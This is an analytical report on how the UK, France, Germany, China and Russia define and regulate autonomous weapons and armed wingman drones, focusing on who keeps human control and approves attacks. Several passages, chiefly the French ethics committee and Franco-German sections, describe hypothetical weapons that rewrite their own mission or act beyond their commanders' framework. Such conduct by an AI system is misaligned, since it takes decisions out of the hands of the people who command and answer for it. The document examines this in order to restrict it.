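The UK Ministry of Defence had promised the Lords a directive that would turn its principles into procedures. It issued one internally by May 2024 and published a version that November as Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). The directive covers every defence project that includes AI, and separates what staff "must" do from what they "should" do. Its cover note acknowledges that many supporting tools were unfinished, describes the directive as an "aiming point or ideal end state", and tells teams that cannot yet comply to understand the risk and plan a route to compliance.

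The ministry does not list acceptable weapons. It reasons that compliance depends on how a system does something rather than what it does, so almost any concept could turn out acceptable or unacceptable. It accepts that some concepts might be impossible to deliver responsibly but thinks it "much more likely" that a concept could succeed if teams follow the process. This partly answers the question raised in the Lords in 2022, though it gives officers a procedure without examples.

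The directive now treats context-appropriate involvement, the 2022 phrase, as the means of achieving "meaningful human control" over the system's operation and effects. For each agreed context of use, a project must set out where people are involved and who is ultimately accountable. If the context changes, staff must reassess how people control the system. They must also analyse how work is divided between people and AI in every mode and at every level of autonomy, to ensure that people remain "accountable for, and in control of" the effects. A wingman with one mode that waits for approval and another that does not would need this analysis for both.

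Each of the ministry's main organisations, including the command that runs the Royal Air Force, must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. All had done so by the time of a 2025 progress report, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*. The officer must ensure proper checks across all of the organisation's AI projects. When a system moves from development to operational use, the officer on the receiving side must understand and accept the risk. Australia instead names an Accountable Officer for each AI capability. Neither country's officers would be the ones approving a shot.

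Approval depends on an ethical risk rating that combines how bad an outcome would be with how likely it is:

| Rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The ministry's second most senior civil servant, or ministers in exceptional cases |
| Major | Defence-wide oversight, for example through the committee that approves investments |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation running the project, which may delegate further |

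AI used to produce physical force merits special attention, and projects must go to the ministry's central AI policy unit if their ethical risk warrants ownership at the top. The rating measures *residual* risk, the danger that remains if the safeguards work as intended. This is ordinary practice in risk management, but it matters for a drone whose main safeguard is a boundary on a map, because the boundary may fail if an enemy disturbs the drone's navigation. A rating that assumes the boundary works could send the project to an approver who is not senior enough. The directive partly guards against this by requiring teams to analyse reasonable failures and security threats, and to demonstrate that the system behaves safely in conditions they did not design it for.

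The directive calls for a review at least every two years, so the first was due around November 2026. The November 2024 version appears to be the latest public one. The ministry has not released the second part, which contains guidance and the tools for assessing ethical risk, so outsiders cannot tell what would make an armed drone "severe" rather than "moderate".

### Pressure for more autonomy since 2025

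Britain's Strategic Defence Review of 2025 treated AI as key to stronger armed forces, and the ministry presented its new responsible-AI officers as the way to govern it. The later Defence Investment Plan provides more than US$6.6 billion for autonomous systems by 2030, according to *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (War on the Rocks, 2026). The article called for mandatory testing and more openness about how the forces use AI.

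The ministry began reviewing its rules on autonomous systems in February 2026 because it no longer thought them suited to the times, according to TecnoAndroid's *Armi autonome, il Regno Unito apre all'uccisione senza controllo umano*, an Italian news report. In late May the armed forces minister, Al Carns, told the *Financial Times* that it must be possible to take the human out of the process when necessary, since Britain's adversaries would not observe the same limits. *Βρετανία* (2026), in the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, reports that he saw no conflict between this and government policy. In Riga, he pointed out that some British missiles already fly towards a target, identify it and strike with little human involvement, as Info7's *Evalúa Reino Unido usar armas sin intervención humana* reports.

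Carns was right about the text of the 2022 statement. The published policy has allowed control through preset parameters since 2022, so it does not require humans to always choose targets. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) described officials as considering whether to lift such requirements. The officials may have had unpublished rules or established practice in mind, and relaxing those could change a great deal without any change to the statement.

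Carns's missiles are also a weaker precedent than they appear. A crew that fires a missile at a radar contact has normally chosen that contact or a small group of contacts, and the missile flies for minutes at most. A loyal wingman can search for much longer, carry several missiles and fly more than one sortie.

After the CCW's members agreed in November 2026 to work on an instrument, Luke Pollard, the minister for defence readiness and industry, told Parliament that Britain had joined the consensus. UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document* reports that the work includes considering a legally binding protocol. Pollard said that Britain would have context-appropriate human involvement in its use of autonomous weapons that detect, select and engage targets, and that people must remain responsible and accountable for decisions on the use of force. He did not mention a person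 approving each attack.

The same month, the charity Action on Armed Violence criticised the ministry in *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026) for failing to record civilian harm while planning autonomous targeting. The government counts investigation after an attack as part of human control. Poor records would weaken those investigations, because targeting errors that go unrecorded cannot be corrected.

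### From StormShroud to armed wingmen

The Royal Air Force's strategy for autonomous collaborative platforms, published in March 2024, groups them into expendable, attritable and survivable tiers. These tiers do not determine who controls a weapon. A drone in any tier could attack alone or need a person's approval.

Ground crews of the air force's 216 Squadron have operated StormShroud, the first of these platforms to enter service, since 2025. The small drone carries a jammer that interferes with enemy radars to protect Typhoon and F-35 fighters. It has no weapons, so nobody needs authority to release them. Its software may still have to work out which radar signals to jam. However, the 2022 rule concerns weapons that attack targets, and jamming a radar is not normally an attack under the law of war, which defines an attack as an act of violence. Joint Service Publication 936 would still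 apply to any AI on board.

An armed successor would fall under the rule. Under ministers' general statements to Parliament, people will be involved when it fires, but the statements leave open whether that involvement would come from the pilot of a nearby Typhoon, an officer on the ground or limits loaded before take-off. If Britain bought the drone abroad, the responsible officer would have to be satisfied that the AI met British policy. That could matter soon, because in September 2026 Britain announced a partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy.

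### A ten-minute order to attack one type of aircraft

Suppose a controller orders a British armed wingman to attack any Su-27, a Russian-designed fighter, that it finds inside a marked area during the next ten minutes. The drone would be a fully autonomous weapon under the Lords committee's definition, because it could find, select and engage a target without further human intervention.

The published policy would probably allow the order in some circumstances. A person has set the operational parameters, which counts as a form of control under the 2022 statement. The directive requires limits on an AI system's behaviour, which may be "geospatial, temporal, or functional". The order sets all three by specifying an area, a period and a type of target.

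The order could still fail if its limits don't suit the situation. Both Russia and Ukraine fly the Su-27, so if Ukrainian aircraft might enter the area, a drone that recognises only the type could shoot down a friendly one. Airliners are also a risk. One cruising at 900 kilometres an hour covers 150 kilometres in ten minutes, so either somebody must know what is flying well outside the area or the drone must reliably tell an airliner from a fighter. A person watching a good radar picture could deal with both problems by cancelling the order, as long as the link works.

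The table applies the published texts to variations on the case. The judgements in the last column are inferences, because the government has not ruled on such an order.

| Situation | Human control during the ten minutes | Would the policy allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Open sea, closed to other traffic, working link | Preset limits, and a controller who can cancel | Probably, after legal review and approval of the risk |
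| The same place, link jammed | Preset limits only | Possibly, if tests show that the drone keeps to its limits without a link |
| Near a civil air route or friendly Su-27s, link jammed | Preset limits that do not exclude the wrong aircraft | Probably not, because the limits do not suit the context |
| Any aircraft the software judges hostile, no set area or time | Almost none after launch | Hard to reconcile with the 2022 rule |

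Before any of this, the ministry would have to review the weapon's legality, rate the ethical risk and document how people would control it in that use. Commanders would then have to apply the confidential rules of engagement, which could require a person to approve every shot even if the policy does not.

The policy doesn't set a maximum time, a maximum area or a minimum standard of identification. The time allowed could grow from ten minutes to an hour, and the number of aircraft types from one to twelve, without crossing any published threshold. Officials would have to decide at each change whether the human involvement still suited the context. The directive obliges them to re-examine control when the context of use changes, but the ministry that makes this judgement is also the one that wants the weapon.

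## French, German and other European policy on autonomous weapons

France and Germany, unlike Britain, have endorsed a definition of the "fully autonomous" weapons they want to ban. It covers only weapons that can set or change their own mission without human approval, so a ban could still allow a drone to find, choose and attack targets by itself within limits set by a commander.

### The line that the French ethics committee drew

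In April 2019 the French armed forces minister, Florence Parly, ruled out fully autonomous weapons, promising that "Terminator will not parade on Bastille Day". In January 2020 she set up a Defence Ethics Committee to advise ministers and asked it about lethal autonomous weapons. The committee replied in its *Opinion on the integration of autonomy into lethal weapon systems* (2021).

The committee defined a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can change its own rules of operation, particularly for engaging targets, and go beyond the framework that its commanders gave it. Such a system can act without any human command having assessed the situation. The committee contrasted this with a "partially autonomous" lethal weapon system, in which a commander assesses the situation and then assigns tasks to the software within limits of time and space. These tasks may include identifying, classifying,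 intercepting and engaging a target.

The category therefore does not depend on whether the weapon waits for a person's approval before it fires. A drone with orders to attack any Su-27 in a marked area for ten minutes would be partially autonomous if it could not extend the area, the time or the list of targets. The ICRC would call the same drone an autonomous weapon system. Two French members of parliament, Gouttefarde and Ganay, would probably have agreed with the ICRC, because in a 2020 report they defined lethal autonomous weapons as those that choose and engage a target without human intervention in a changing environment. The committee quoted their definition but adopted its own.

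Much of the committee's case against fully autonomous weapons is that the French constitution requires the president and the government to be free to direct the armed forces, and they could not control a weapon that rewrote its own mission. This argument supports the committee's distinction between such weapons and drones that stay within their orders, because the latter leave the chain of command intact.

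The humanitarian argument fits less well. The committee described a soldier under threat from an armed person with an adult's build and a child's features. Soldiers do not always resolve that dilemma the same way, so engineers could hardly program an answer. But the same dilemma would arise with a partially autonomous weapon that used the same software to identify and engage targets. The safeguard then is the commander's choice of where to send it, which may be enough over empty sea but is unlikely to be enough over a town.

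### The conditions

One committee member wrote in War on the Rocks that partially autonomous weapons "could be ethically acceptable under certain conditions". The committee grouped those conditions under five headings and attached 25 guidelines:

- **Command.** For each mission a commander defines the target, the limits of space and time, the constraints and the rules of engagement. Only the chain of command may change the targets during a mission or cancel it.
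- **Risk control.** The armed forces analyse the risks, validate the weapon technically and in operations, and collect reports on how it behaves in use.
- **Compliance.** Lawyers check the weapon throughout its life, and again when an innovation changes its functions enough to cast doubt on the earlier review.
- **Competence.** Everyone from strategic leaders to operators receives training, including on the tendency to trust a machine blindly.
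- **Confidence.** Engineers qualify the critical automated functions, France keeps control of the hardware and software, and a formal document records who is responsible for what.

Some guidelines are especially relevant to teams of drones. In an emergency, the system must alert the chain of command, which must explicitly approve any new framework. One partially autonomous weapon must not be able to give another a mission outside the original framework without that approval. The committee also preferred to keep machine learning off-line, so that a drone does not learn new behaviour during a sortie.

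None of the guidelines requires a person to approve each shot. The committee accepted that human control may consist of supervising high-level goals, as long as the supervisor has enough information to predict what the system will do next and can take over. It listed several possible means of taking over, including constant communication, an order to return to base and a self-destruction mechanism for when the link fails. It also asked whether targeting and opening fire are special functions that machines should never perform, and left the answer to a risk analysis with nothing excluded in advance.

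The committee conceded that commanders might, in exceptional cases, welcome a weapon that gained them an advantage by overriding its specifications. Instead of relying on proper use alone, it therefore said that safeguards had to be built into the design and the organisation, so that a commander under pressure could not remove the drone's limits. The French text is firmer here than the British one, which has no equivalent rule about what the software must be unable to do.

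### The Rafale's combat drone

The committee only advises. According to the technology news site ActuIA, the ministry said it would study the opinion and condemned any wish to develop, use or export weapons able to change their rules for lethal force beyond their original framework. This wording is almost identical to the committee's definition, so the ministry accepted that limit at once, though this does not show whether it later adopted the guidelines.

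The first large test of these policies is the stealthy drone that France plans to fly with the Rafale fighter. Sébastien Lecornu, then the armed forces minister, announced its development on 8 October 2024. Three days later, the French Ministry of the Armed Forces' *Rafale standard F5* (2024) named Dassault Aviation, Thales and Safran as the companies with the first development contracts. The best-known statement about control of the drone is from its manufacturer. Dassault Aviation's *Unmanned combat aerial vehicle program kicks off* (2024) promised "autonomous control (with man-in-the-loop)" and said the drone would contribute to French air power by 2033. According to Wall's *France Moves Forward On Rafale F5, UCAV*, Dassault also said that the person in the loop would be a member of the Rafale's crew.

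If Dassault means that the drone cannot attack until the crew approves, it has promised more than the ethics committee asked for. But the bracket in its sentence follows "control", which could mean flying the aircraft and giving it tasks, much as Joyce's label for the Ghost Bat did. Dassault's description of a drone due in the 2030s also does not bind the air force. No public French document appears to establish whether the drone will need the crew's approval to attack, or to examine how the committee's conditions apply to it.

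Someone would have to define a framework for each sortie, and the drone's software would have to be unable to act outside it. If the crew wanted the drone to attack a type of target outside the framework, someone in the chain of command would have to approve the change. The committee left open whether the Rafale's crew could give that approval. It said that the principle of subsidiarity, under which decisions are made at the lowest suitable level, still applies, and that the command sets the degree of control for each piece of equipment and each context.

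In January 2025 the committee returned to the subject in a wider opinion, the French Ministry of the Armed Forces' *Opinion on the use of artificial intelligence technologies* (2025). It maintained that nobody can assign responsibility to a machine, and said that people must assess risks and decide whether to accept them. It also called for a full legal review whenever the forces build AI into a system, particularly for identification, classification or opening fire. The committee put new emphasis on adjusting automation to the intensity of combat, which it said constantly influences how much a command delegates, citing the wars in Ukraine and the Near East. In a saturation attack or high-intensity combat, it wrote, "it must be possible to automate certain tasks", and commanders and their delegates should be able to adjust the level of automation of certain functions.

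The committee did not apply this to the Rafale's drone, but an obvious way to do so would be to give the aircraft more than one setting. The drone would wait for approval of each attack in one setting and attack within its framework without further approval in another. "Man in the loop" would then describe the setting in use. The 2021 opinion already allowed commands to vary the degree of control, but by 2025 the committee was asking designers to provide for such changes.

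### What Germany means by human control

Germany (2024) told the CCW's member states in a working paper that weapons may be developed, deployed or used only "within a framework of human control". It wants to prohibit fully autonomous weapons and regulate weapons with autonomous functions. The paper does not define human control, and Germany suggests that the wording matters little because states broadly agree on the substance "whatever language countries choose".

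The Foreign Office was a little more specific in November 2026. HeadTopics' *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter*, a repost of a heise online report, quotes it as seeking a ban on fully autonomous weapons that are *vollständig der Verfügungsgewalt des Menschen entzogen* (wholly removed from people's power to direct them). The ministry called human control "absolutely necessary" in developing and using weapons with autonomous functions.

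The word "wholly" narrows the ban considerably. A controller who launches a drone, confines it to an area and can recall it still has some control over it. If the enemy jams the link, nobody can recall the drone, but the limits set before take-off still apply. Germany's joint proposals with France treat such limits as one part of human control, so a jammed drone that stays within them would probably be regulated rather than prohibited.

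Germany's official "Concept of the Bundeswehr", as quoted in the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *AI based defense systems* (2021), treats decision-makers' personal responsibility and the carrying out of their will "in every situation" as characteristic features of military leadership. The French committee has much the same concern about the chain of command. Neither principle defines how specific a commander's order must be.

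### The Franco-German proposals in the CCW

In September 2021 France and Germany submitted their *Outline for a normative and operational framework* (2021) to the CCW expert group. Under this proposal, states would commit not to develop, produce, acquire, deploy or use lethal weapons that operate "completely outside human chain of command and control". They could have other lethal weapons with autonomous features under conditions that include legal review, testing to show that the weapon behaves predictably, limits of space and time that vary with the situation, and a rule that accountability never passes to a machine.

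Before a mission, human commanders would define or validate its objective, the types of target and the limits of area and time. A person would have to approve any substantial change to those parameters during the mission. The weapon would also have communication links and a way to deactivate it if necessary, "unless technically not feasible". This exception is large for a loyal wingman, because jamming could make deactivation infeasible just when a controller wanted it.

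Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden (2022) proposed the same structure under the name "two-tier approach", which would outlaw one set of weapons and regulate another. Sweden, which builds the Gripen fighter, thereby endorsed the mission limits and the exception for deactivation. Italy signed a March 2024 paper with Bulgaria, Denmark, France, Germany, Luxembourg and Norway, which France (2024) attached to its submission to the UN Secretary-General. The paper finally defined systems "completely outside human control" as those able to set their own objectives, or to modify their initial programme or mission framework, without any human validation. The seven governments thereby adopted the French committee's 2021 definition.

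The 2021 and 2022 papers also require people to be able to exercise their judgement about humanitarian law and "thus take critical decisions over the use of force". This is hard to read as a demand that a person approve every attack, because the 2024 paper would regulate most weapons that, once activated, identify, select, track and apply force to targets "without further human intervention". If a person had to approve each attack, there would be no such weapons to regulate. The critical decisions must then include the earlier decision to send the weapon out with a given framework, and a drone could choose which aircraft to shoot down within that framework.

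The expert group (GGE on LAWS) has moved towards similar terms. Its provisional draft, the *Rolling text* (2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target.

It is less clear what the two-tier approach would prohibit today. French military doctrine states that fully autonomous systems "do not yet exist", and commanders have little reason to want a weapon that invents its own objectives. Campaigners could fairly object, as Article 36 did to Britain's promise in 2013, that the ban on fully autonomous systems excludes almost nothing. However, the 2024 paper would also forbid weapons whose effects nobody can limit, anticipate and control in the circumstances of their use, and would restrict the targets, duration, area and scale of the rest. Those restrictions would constrain a loyal wingman more than the ban on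 fully autonomous systems, but the paper sets no numerical limits.

### The working group on the Future Combat Air System

Germany has also tried to answer the question within the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), a French, German and Spanish project for a new fighter and the drones to fly with it. Airbus, the lead company for the German part, and Fraunhofer FKIE, a German research institute for communication and ergonomics, started an expert panel on responsible technology in 2019. Airbus' *FCAS responsible use of new technologies* (2020) announced it as an independent body that would propose ethical and legal "guard rails". The panel's participants included the German defence and foreign ministries, universities, foundations and think tanks.

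According to Fraunhofer's *Future Combat Air System*, the members answer only to their conscience and the group publishes its results. However, a membership list from the FCAS Forum, the group's website, includes Airbus's head of FCAS alongside the researchers. This gives the group a way to influence the design, but it also means that the manufacturer helps to set its own limits. The group was German at first. FCAS Forum's *FCAS AG Technical Responsibility, Minutes of the Meeting* records a plan to involve French and Spanish participants for the first time in October 2021, two years after the group began.

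The FCAS expert panel's declared aim was stricter than either government's policy. Defense Mirror's *Franco German FCAS Sets Up Expert Commission For Responsible Use of Technologies* reports the goal of keeping a responsible person in full control of the system "at all times and whatever the circumstances". The diplomats' papers allow for circumstances in which deactivation is not feasible. Taken literally, the panel's goal would require a drone to stop attacking when its link fails, unless its designers could argue that limits set before take-off amount to full control.

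FCAS Forum's *The Responsible Use of AI in FCAS* (2021) summarises a white paper in which Airbus engineers made a first attempt at turning principles into requirements. They chose eight operational uses of AI in the system and checked them against the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, a questionnaire by an EU expert group. The questionnaire covers oversight and transparency, but it was not written for air combat.

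Airbus then hired Fraunhofer FKIE and DMI Solutions to build a demonstrator of explainable AI, which is software that shows people the reasons for its output. Fraunhofer FKIE's *How to implement ethical and legal principles for AI in defence* says that former fighter pilots, Airbus engineers and members of the expert group would take part, and that the work should lay foundations for the system's certification and ethical approval. The announcement gives no results, so it does not show whether pilots who see the software's reasons reject more of its mistakes than pilots who see only a symbol.

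Public summaries of the group's work describe its aims and methods in more detail than any conclusions about how pilots should approve targets proposed by software. The French ethics committee has been more direct, warning in 2021 that operators may stop questioning a weapon's suggestions. In 2025 it said that operators must keep the right to decide differently from the machine and that commanders in doubt should check whenever possible. But the 2025 opinion also calls for decision aids robust enough to offer reliable "instinctive solutions" to an overloaded decision-maker. A pilot supervising drones while flying a fighter among enemy missiles is likely to be overloaded, with little time to question those solutions.

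### Whether rearmament has changed the wording

France and Germany agree on most of the policy that affects loyal wingmen. Both governments would ban weapons that escape human command, both accept weapons that attack on their own within a commander's limits, and both leave open how wide those limits may be. France explains its position through its constitution and chain of command, and Germany through human control in general. They also differ on the form of an agreement. In 2024 France supported a new protocol to the CCW. Germany told heise online in November 2026 that it was ready to negotiate a binding protocol but did not rule out supporting another mandate that could win consensus.

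War and rearmament have increased the pressure for autonomy. A 2026 summary report on drones by the French Senate says AI is shortening decision loops and encouraging ever more autonomous systems, and cites President Zelensky's announcement in April 2026 of the first battle won by robotic systems alone. Yet the definition of what to ban has hardly changed. Germany's wording in November 2026 matches the two-tier papers of 2021 to 2024, and no French or German minister in these texts makes a remark like Al Carns's about taking the human out of the process. They had less need to, since the weapons they propose to regulate can already attack without a person's approval.

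The CCW expert group now has two years to develop an instrument, which may bring the next change in policy. The United States had wanted five years, according to HeadTopics, while Germany considers the end-of-2028 deadline important. If the group meets the deadline, France would know the rules several years before the Rafale's drone is due.

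## Chinese and Russian official positions on autonomous weapons

China, like France and Germany, has called for a ban on some autonomous weapons, but it describes them so narrowly that the ban would almost never cover a loyal wingman. Russia opposes any new ban. Both governments say that people should control these weapons, and neither has published a rule on who must approve a drone attack.

### China's five features

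China's earliest proposal sounded fairly strict. In *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW 5th Review* (2016), China supported a legally binding protocol modelled on the CCW's protocol on blinding laser weapons, which bans lasers designed to blind people permanently. It also wanted the human role strictly defined rather than left to vague concepts.

In April 2018 China gave the expert group a definition of lethal autonomous weapons that listed five features. Kania (2018) quotes it in full in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. Elsa Kania was then a researcher on the Chinese military at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

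To see how the definition works, suppose a controller orders an armed drone to attack any F-16 inside a marked area of sea. Nobody approves individual shots, but the controller is watching and can recall the drone.

| Feature | What China means by it | Does the drone have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Enough explosive payload to kill, and the means to use it | Yes |
| Autonomy | No human intervention or control during the entire task | No, because the controller is supervising and can change the order |
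| Impossibility of termination | No way to stop the device once it has started | No, because the controller can recall it |
| Indiscriminate effect | It kills and maims whatever the conditions, scenarios and targets | No, if it reliably attacks only F-16s in the area |
| Evolution | It learns from its surroundings and expands its functions beyond what people expect | No, if engineers fix the software before take-off |

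The ICRC would call this drone an autonomous weapon system, but the ability to recall it would be enough to exclude it from China's definition. A drone that attacked only after a person had approved each target would fit that definition even less.

Jamming complicates the example because the controller can no longer recall the drone. But China's phrase "no way to terminate" fits a machine built without an off switch better than one that has temporarily lost its radio link. The jammed drone would also still attack only F-16s in the marked area, so it would not have the indiscriminate effect.

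The requirement that the weapon kill indiscriminately narrows the definition most. Humanitarian law already forbids indiscriminate attacks, so a weapon that killed regardless of target would have almost no lawful use. A treaty banning such weapons would add little except a clear rule that states could invoke before anyone used one.

China was not alone in considering a "stop button". According to a United Nations summary of the April 2018 discussions, delegations considered one as a possible defining characteristic of autonomous weapons. It is more unusual to require that a weapon have no stop button before a ban applies to it.

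On 13 April 2018 the Chinese delegation announced that it wanted to negotiate a protocol against the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), when campaigners asked what the ban would cover, the delegation replied that it supported banning the use of these weapons but not their development or production. Kania points out that on the same day the Chinese air force published details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms. A ban on use alone would have allowed the contest to go ahead.

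### Unacceptable and acceptable weapons

China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) kept the five features but used them instead to describe "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which states could prohibit through a legal instrument like the one on blinding lasers. The ban would apply to systems with "all of the five characteristics". China added that the list was not exhaustive. Because a weapon must have every listed feature to be banned, each addition would narrow the ban.

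China says "acceptable" weapons may have a high degree of autonomy but are "always under human control". People must be able to use them reliably and in keeping with humanitarian law, and the weapons "can be suspended by human beings at any time". States would regulate them by tier and category, but each would choose its own measures to suit its national situation.

The drone hunting F-16s would be acceptable as long as its link worked. If the enemy jammed the link, nobody could suspend the drone "at any time", so it would no longer be acceptable. It would not be unacceptable either, because it would still lack at least two traits of that category, indiscriminate effect and evolution. A wingman in combat could therefore easily fit neither of China's two categories.

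Requiring a drone to stop attacking whenever it loses contact would be one way to close the gap. This is a natural reading of "at any time", and it would be stricter than the Franco-German proposal of 2021, which excuses states from providing a way to deactivate a weapon where this is technically infeasible. But China did not state this requirement, and it could decide for itself whether its drones needed one.

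The paper divides the "killing chain" into observation, orientation, decision and action. China argued that autonomy in some of these links does not necessarily make a weapon indiscriminate, and it sees no humanitarian concern if software is autonomous only outside the chain, as in a reconnaissance drone. This is a sensible way to treat a wingman that navigates by itself, and it resembles Parasuraman and colleagues' proposal to set a separate level of automation for each function. China did not name a link that people must control.

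China also wanted the expert group to distinguish weapons that attack equipment from weapons that attack people, and offensive weapons from defensive ones. Wingman drones are hard to classify this way because their target may be a crewed fighter, and the same drone can protect a tanker on one mission and escort bombers on the next.

Campaigners noticed that the Chinese and European proposals were becoming similar, since both would ban some weapons and regulate others. Reaching Critical Will cautioned that states still disagreed about which weapons belonged in each group. The seven European governments that signed the March 2024 paper would ban any weapon that could set its own objectives without human validation. China would allow such a weapon if, for example, its operators could switch it off.

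### China's statements from 2023 to 2026

In October 2023 President Xi Jinping launched the Global AI Governance Initiative, which asks states, especially major powers, to keep AI "always under human control". Later that year a United Nations committee voted on a resolution that stressed the urgent need to address autonomous weapons and asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views. According to the United Nations' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023), 164 states voted in favour, five voted against, including Russia, and eight abstained, including China.

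China's clearest recent statement on autonomous weapons is its reply to the Secretary-General (United Nations, 2024). China wrote that there was "considerable uncertainty" about whether existing humanitarian law could cope with these weapons, which might, for example, be unable to distinguish targets or judge proportionality. It wanted states to agree on a definition and then negotiate a binding instrument. It also objected to discussing the weapons apart from their "lethality", and to blanket bans or restrictions that would weaken states' legitimate defences.

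On 27 November 2025 China's State Council Information Office published a white paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), with a part on security governance in "emerging fields". The China Daily report *China releases white paper on arms control* (Zhao, 2025) lists AI, outer space and cyberspace among these fields.

In a CCW working paper of the same date, China (2025) called the convention the most appropriate place to discuss autonomous weapons and supported further work by the expert group. It said that military AI should comply with humanitarian law and minimise collateral casualties. The paper referred readers to China's earlier position papers, but it did not repeat the five features or explain what people should control during an attack.

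By then the expert group was working with a much wider description. Under the GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025, a weapon counts as a lethal autonomous weapon even if an operator set the target's parameters beforehand, as long as nobody intervenes while it identifies, selects and engages the target. The drone hunting F-16s would therefore count, even if a controller could recall it.

The United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons was still divided over lethality when it met in September 2026 for its last session. South Korea suggested adding "with lethal force" to the description of the weapons, and Ireland replied that this would upset a compromise, according to an automatic transcript of the *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The draft already provided that a weapon could be covered even if a particular use of it killed nobody. The wording matters for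 wingmen that shoot down other drones. Because such an attack endangers no pilot, the wingman's owner could argue under a strict test of lethality that the rules did not apply.

### What Chinese military writing adds

China's armed forces have used a broader term than its diplomats. Kania quotes the official dictionary of People's Liberation Army terminology, which in 2011 defined an "artificial intelligence weapon" as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. The definition does not require the weapon to be unstoppable or indiscriminate, so the drone hunting F-16s would fit it. Kania cautions that Chinese military thinking has changed since then.

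Kania uses phrases such as "on the loop" much as Western writers do. In 2018, Kania judged that the Chinese military appeared less averse than Western armed forces to having a human on the loop, though it was likely to insist on being able to control its weapons. This is one analyst's impression of a large institution, formed before China had shown most of its current drones, so it should not carry much weight.

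Chinese military texts also differ in authority. A dictionary standardises vocabulary, and an article by an officer shows what the armed forces are discussing. Only orders and combat regulations could specify which attacks a drone may carry out without permission, and no public Chinese regulation appears to establish who holds release authority over a wingman.

According to Kania, the Chinese military puts centralised control first and hesitates to give even its own people much autonomy, "let alone machines". It also has to remain loyal to the Communist Party, which makes unpredictable software a political risk. Kania mentions a Chinese chatbot that went offline after answering "No" when asked whether it loved the party. There is therefore reason to expect Chinese commanders to want a human to approve attacks, perhaps a senior officer on the ground rather than the pilot flying beside the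 drone. But the further away the approver is, the more approval depends on communication links that an enemy can jam, so a commander who distrusts subordinates might prefer to set tight limits on the drone before take-off.

### Russia: control is necessary, but each state chooses its form

Russia's main military policy on autonomous weapons is the Defence Ministry's concept for developing and using weapons with AI. The ministry unveiled it in July 2022 and presented it at the United Nations in March 2023, according to European Security & Defence's *The State of Autonomy, AI & Robotics for Russia's Ground Vehicles* (2023). The magazine treats the concept as a guide to the autonomy the ministry envisages. It adds that the ministry had not publicly explained how it would move from today's warfare to warfare in which people play a smaller role and eventually none.

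In a 2025 submission to the UN Secretary-General, Russia cited the concept as part of its internal regulation and said that Russian law "fully provides for" the guiding principles on autonomous weapons that the CCW's members approved in 2019. Those principles are non-binding and very general. One is that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, which almost any arrangement could satisfy.

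Russia set out its position on control in most detail in its 2024 paper to the Secretary-General. It defined a lethal autonomous weapon as a "fully autonomous unmanned technical means other than ordnance" that carries out missions "without any involvement of the operator". The exception for ordnance would presumably exclude missiles and bombs, however advanced their targeting. A reusable drone is not ordnance, so a wingman could meet the definition if it completed its mission with no operator involved.

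The rest of the paper shows that "without any involvement" cannot mean that nobody is responsible for the weapon. Russia expects an official to give the weapon a mission and calls human control "an important constrainer". It wrote that the control system should allow "a human operator or the upper-level control system" to change how the weapon operates or deactivate it partly or completely. The phrase "or the upper-level control system" might allow another machine to make that change.

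Russia then insisted that the "specific forms and methods" of human control should remain at each state's discretion, and that a state may ensure control by means other than direct control. Its list of possible means includes:

- limits on the types of target, and on the duration, area and scale of use
- timely intervention and deactivation
- reliability, and testing in real operating conditions
- allowing only trained people to manage the weapon
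- control over the production and disposal of the weapon and its parts

France, Germany and Britain accept several of these, particularly limits that people set before a mission. Russia's list is looser because it treats them all as forms of control without requiring any one of them. Under that list, a state could test a drone thoroughly, train its crew and supervise the factory, then leave every decision during the sortie to software. Russia did mention "continuous operator monitoring" with an emergency stop, but only among measures that "could be effective" against risk.

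Russia also rejected the phrases "meaningful human control" and "form and degree of human involvement", which others use to make stricter demands. It wrote that they have no general relation to law and politicise the discussion. The second phrase is close to Britain's "context-appropriate human involvement".

Russia is more definite about responsibility, which it places on the official who assigns the weapon a mission and orders its use. That official must understand how the weapon works and decide whether using it is advisable. For a wingman, this could be an officer who sent the drone out hours before it met its target. If a fighter pilot then approved the shot, Russia's paper does not make clear how the officer and pilot should share the blame for an error.

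### Why Russia says existing law is enough

Russia holds that humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons. The law already forbids indiscriminate and disproportionate attacks and requires precautions to protect civilians. Whoever plans an operation must decide whether and how to use the weapon within those rules, and Article 36 requires a legal review before the weapon enters service. Russia sees no need for a special review procedure and points out that states have no duty to publish the results of their reviews.

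Russia adds that autonomous weapons could protect civilians better than people do, because they may hit their targets more accurately. Software does not get tired or frightened, but Russia's list of the human causes of error also includes an operator's "moral, religious, and ethical attitudes". Those attitudes can lead an operator to break the law, but also to refuse an unlawful attack. A drone that fires as soon as its firing parameters are met removes both possibilities.

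Russia argues that it is too early for new rules. Russia (2018) wanted the expert group to discuss only future weapons with an "advanced" level of AI and exclude existing systems, however automated. Russia (2021) opposed both a binding instrument and a moratorium, and warned against sorting weapons into "good" and "bad" ones on political grounds. In 2024 it still called talks on rules of behaviour "premature". The argument was stronger in 2018, when diplomats had fewer real systems to examine. By 2024, Russia was describing the benefits of highly automated weapons already in use.

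In October 2025 the Russian Foreign Ministry (2025) called the expert group the best forum for discussing military AI. A year later, when the CCW's review conference considered the group's work, Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Khaama Press reports in *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* that the United States and Israel also opposed the proposed approach to binding rules.

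### Where the two governments agree and differ

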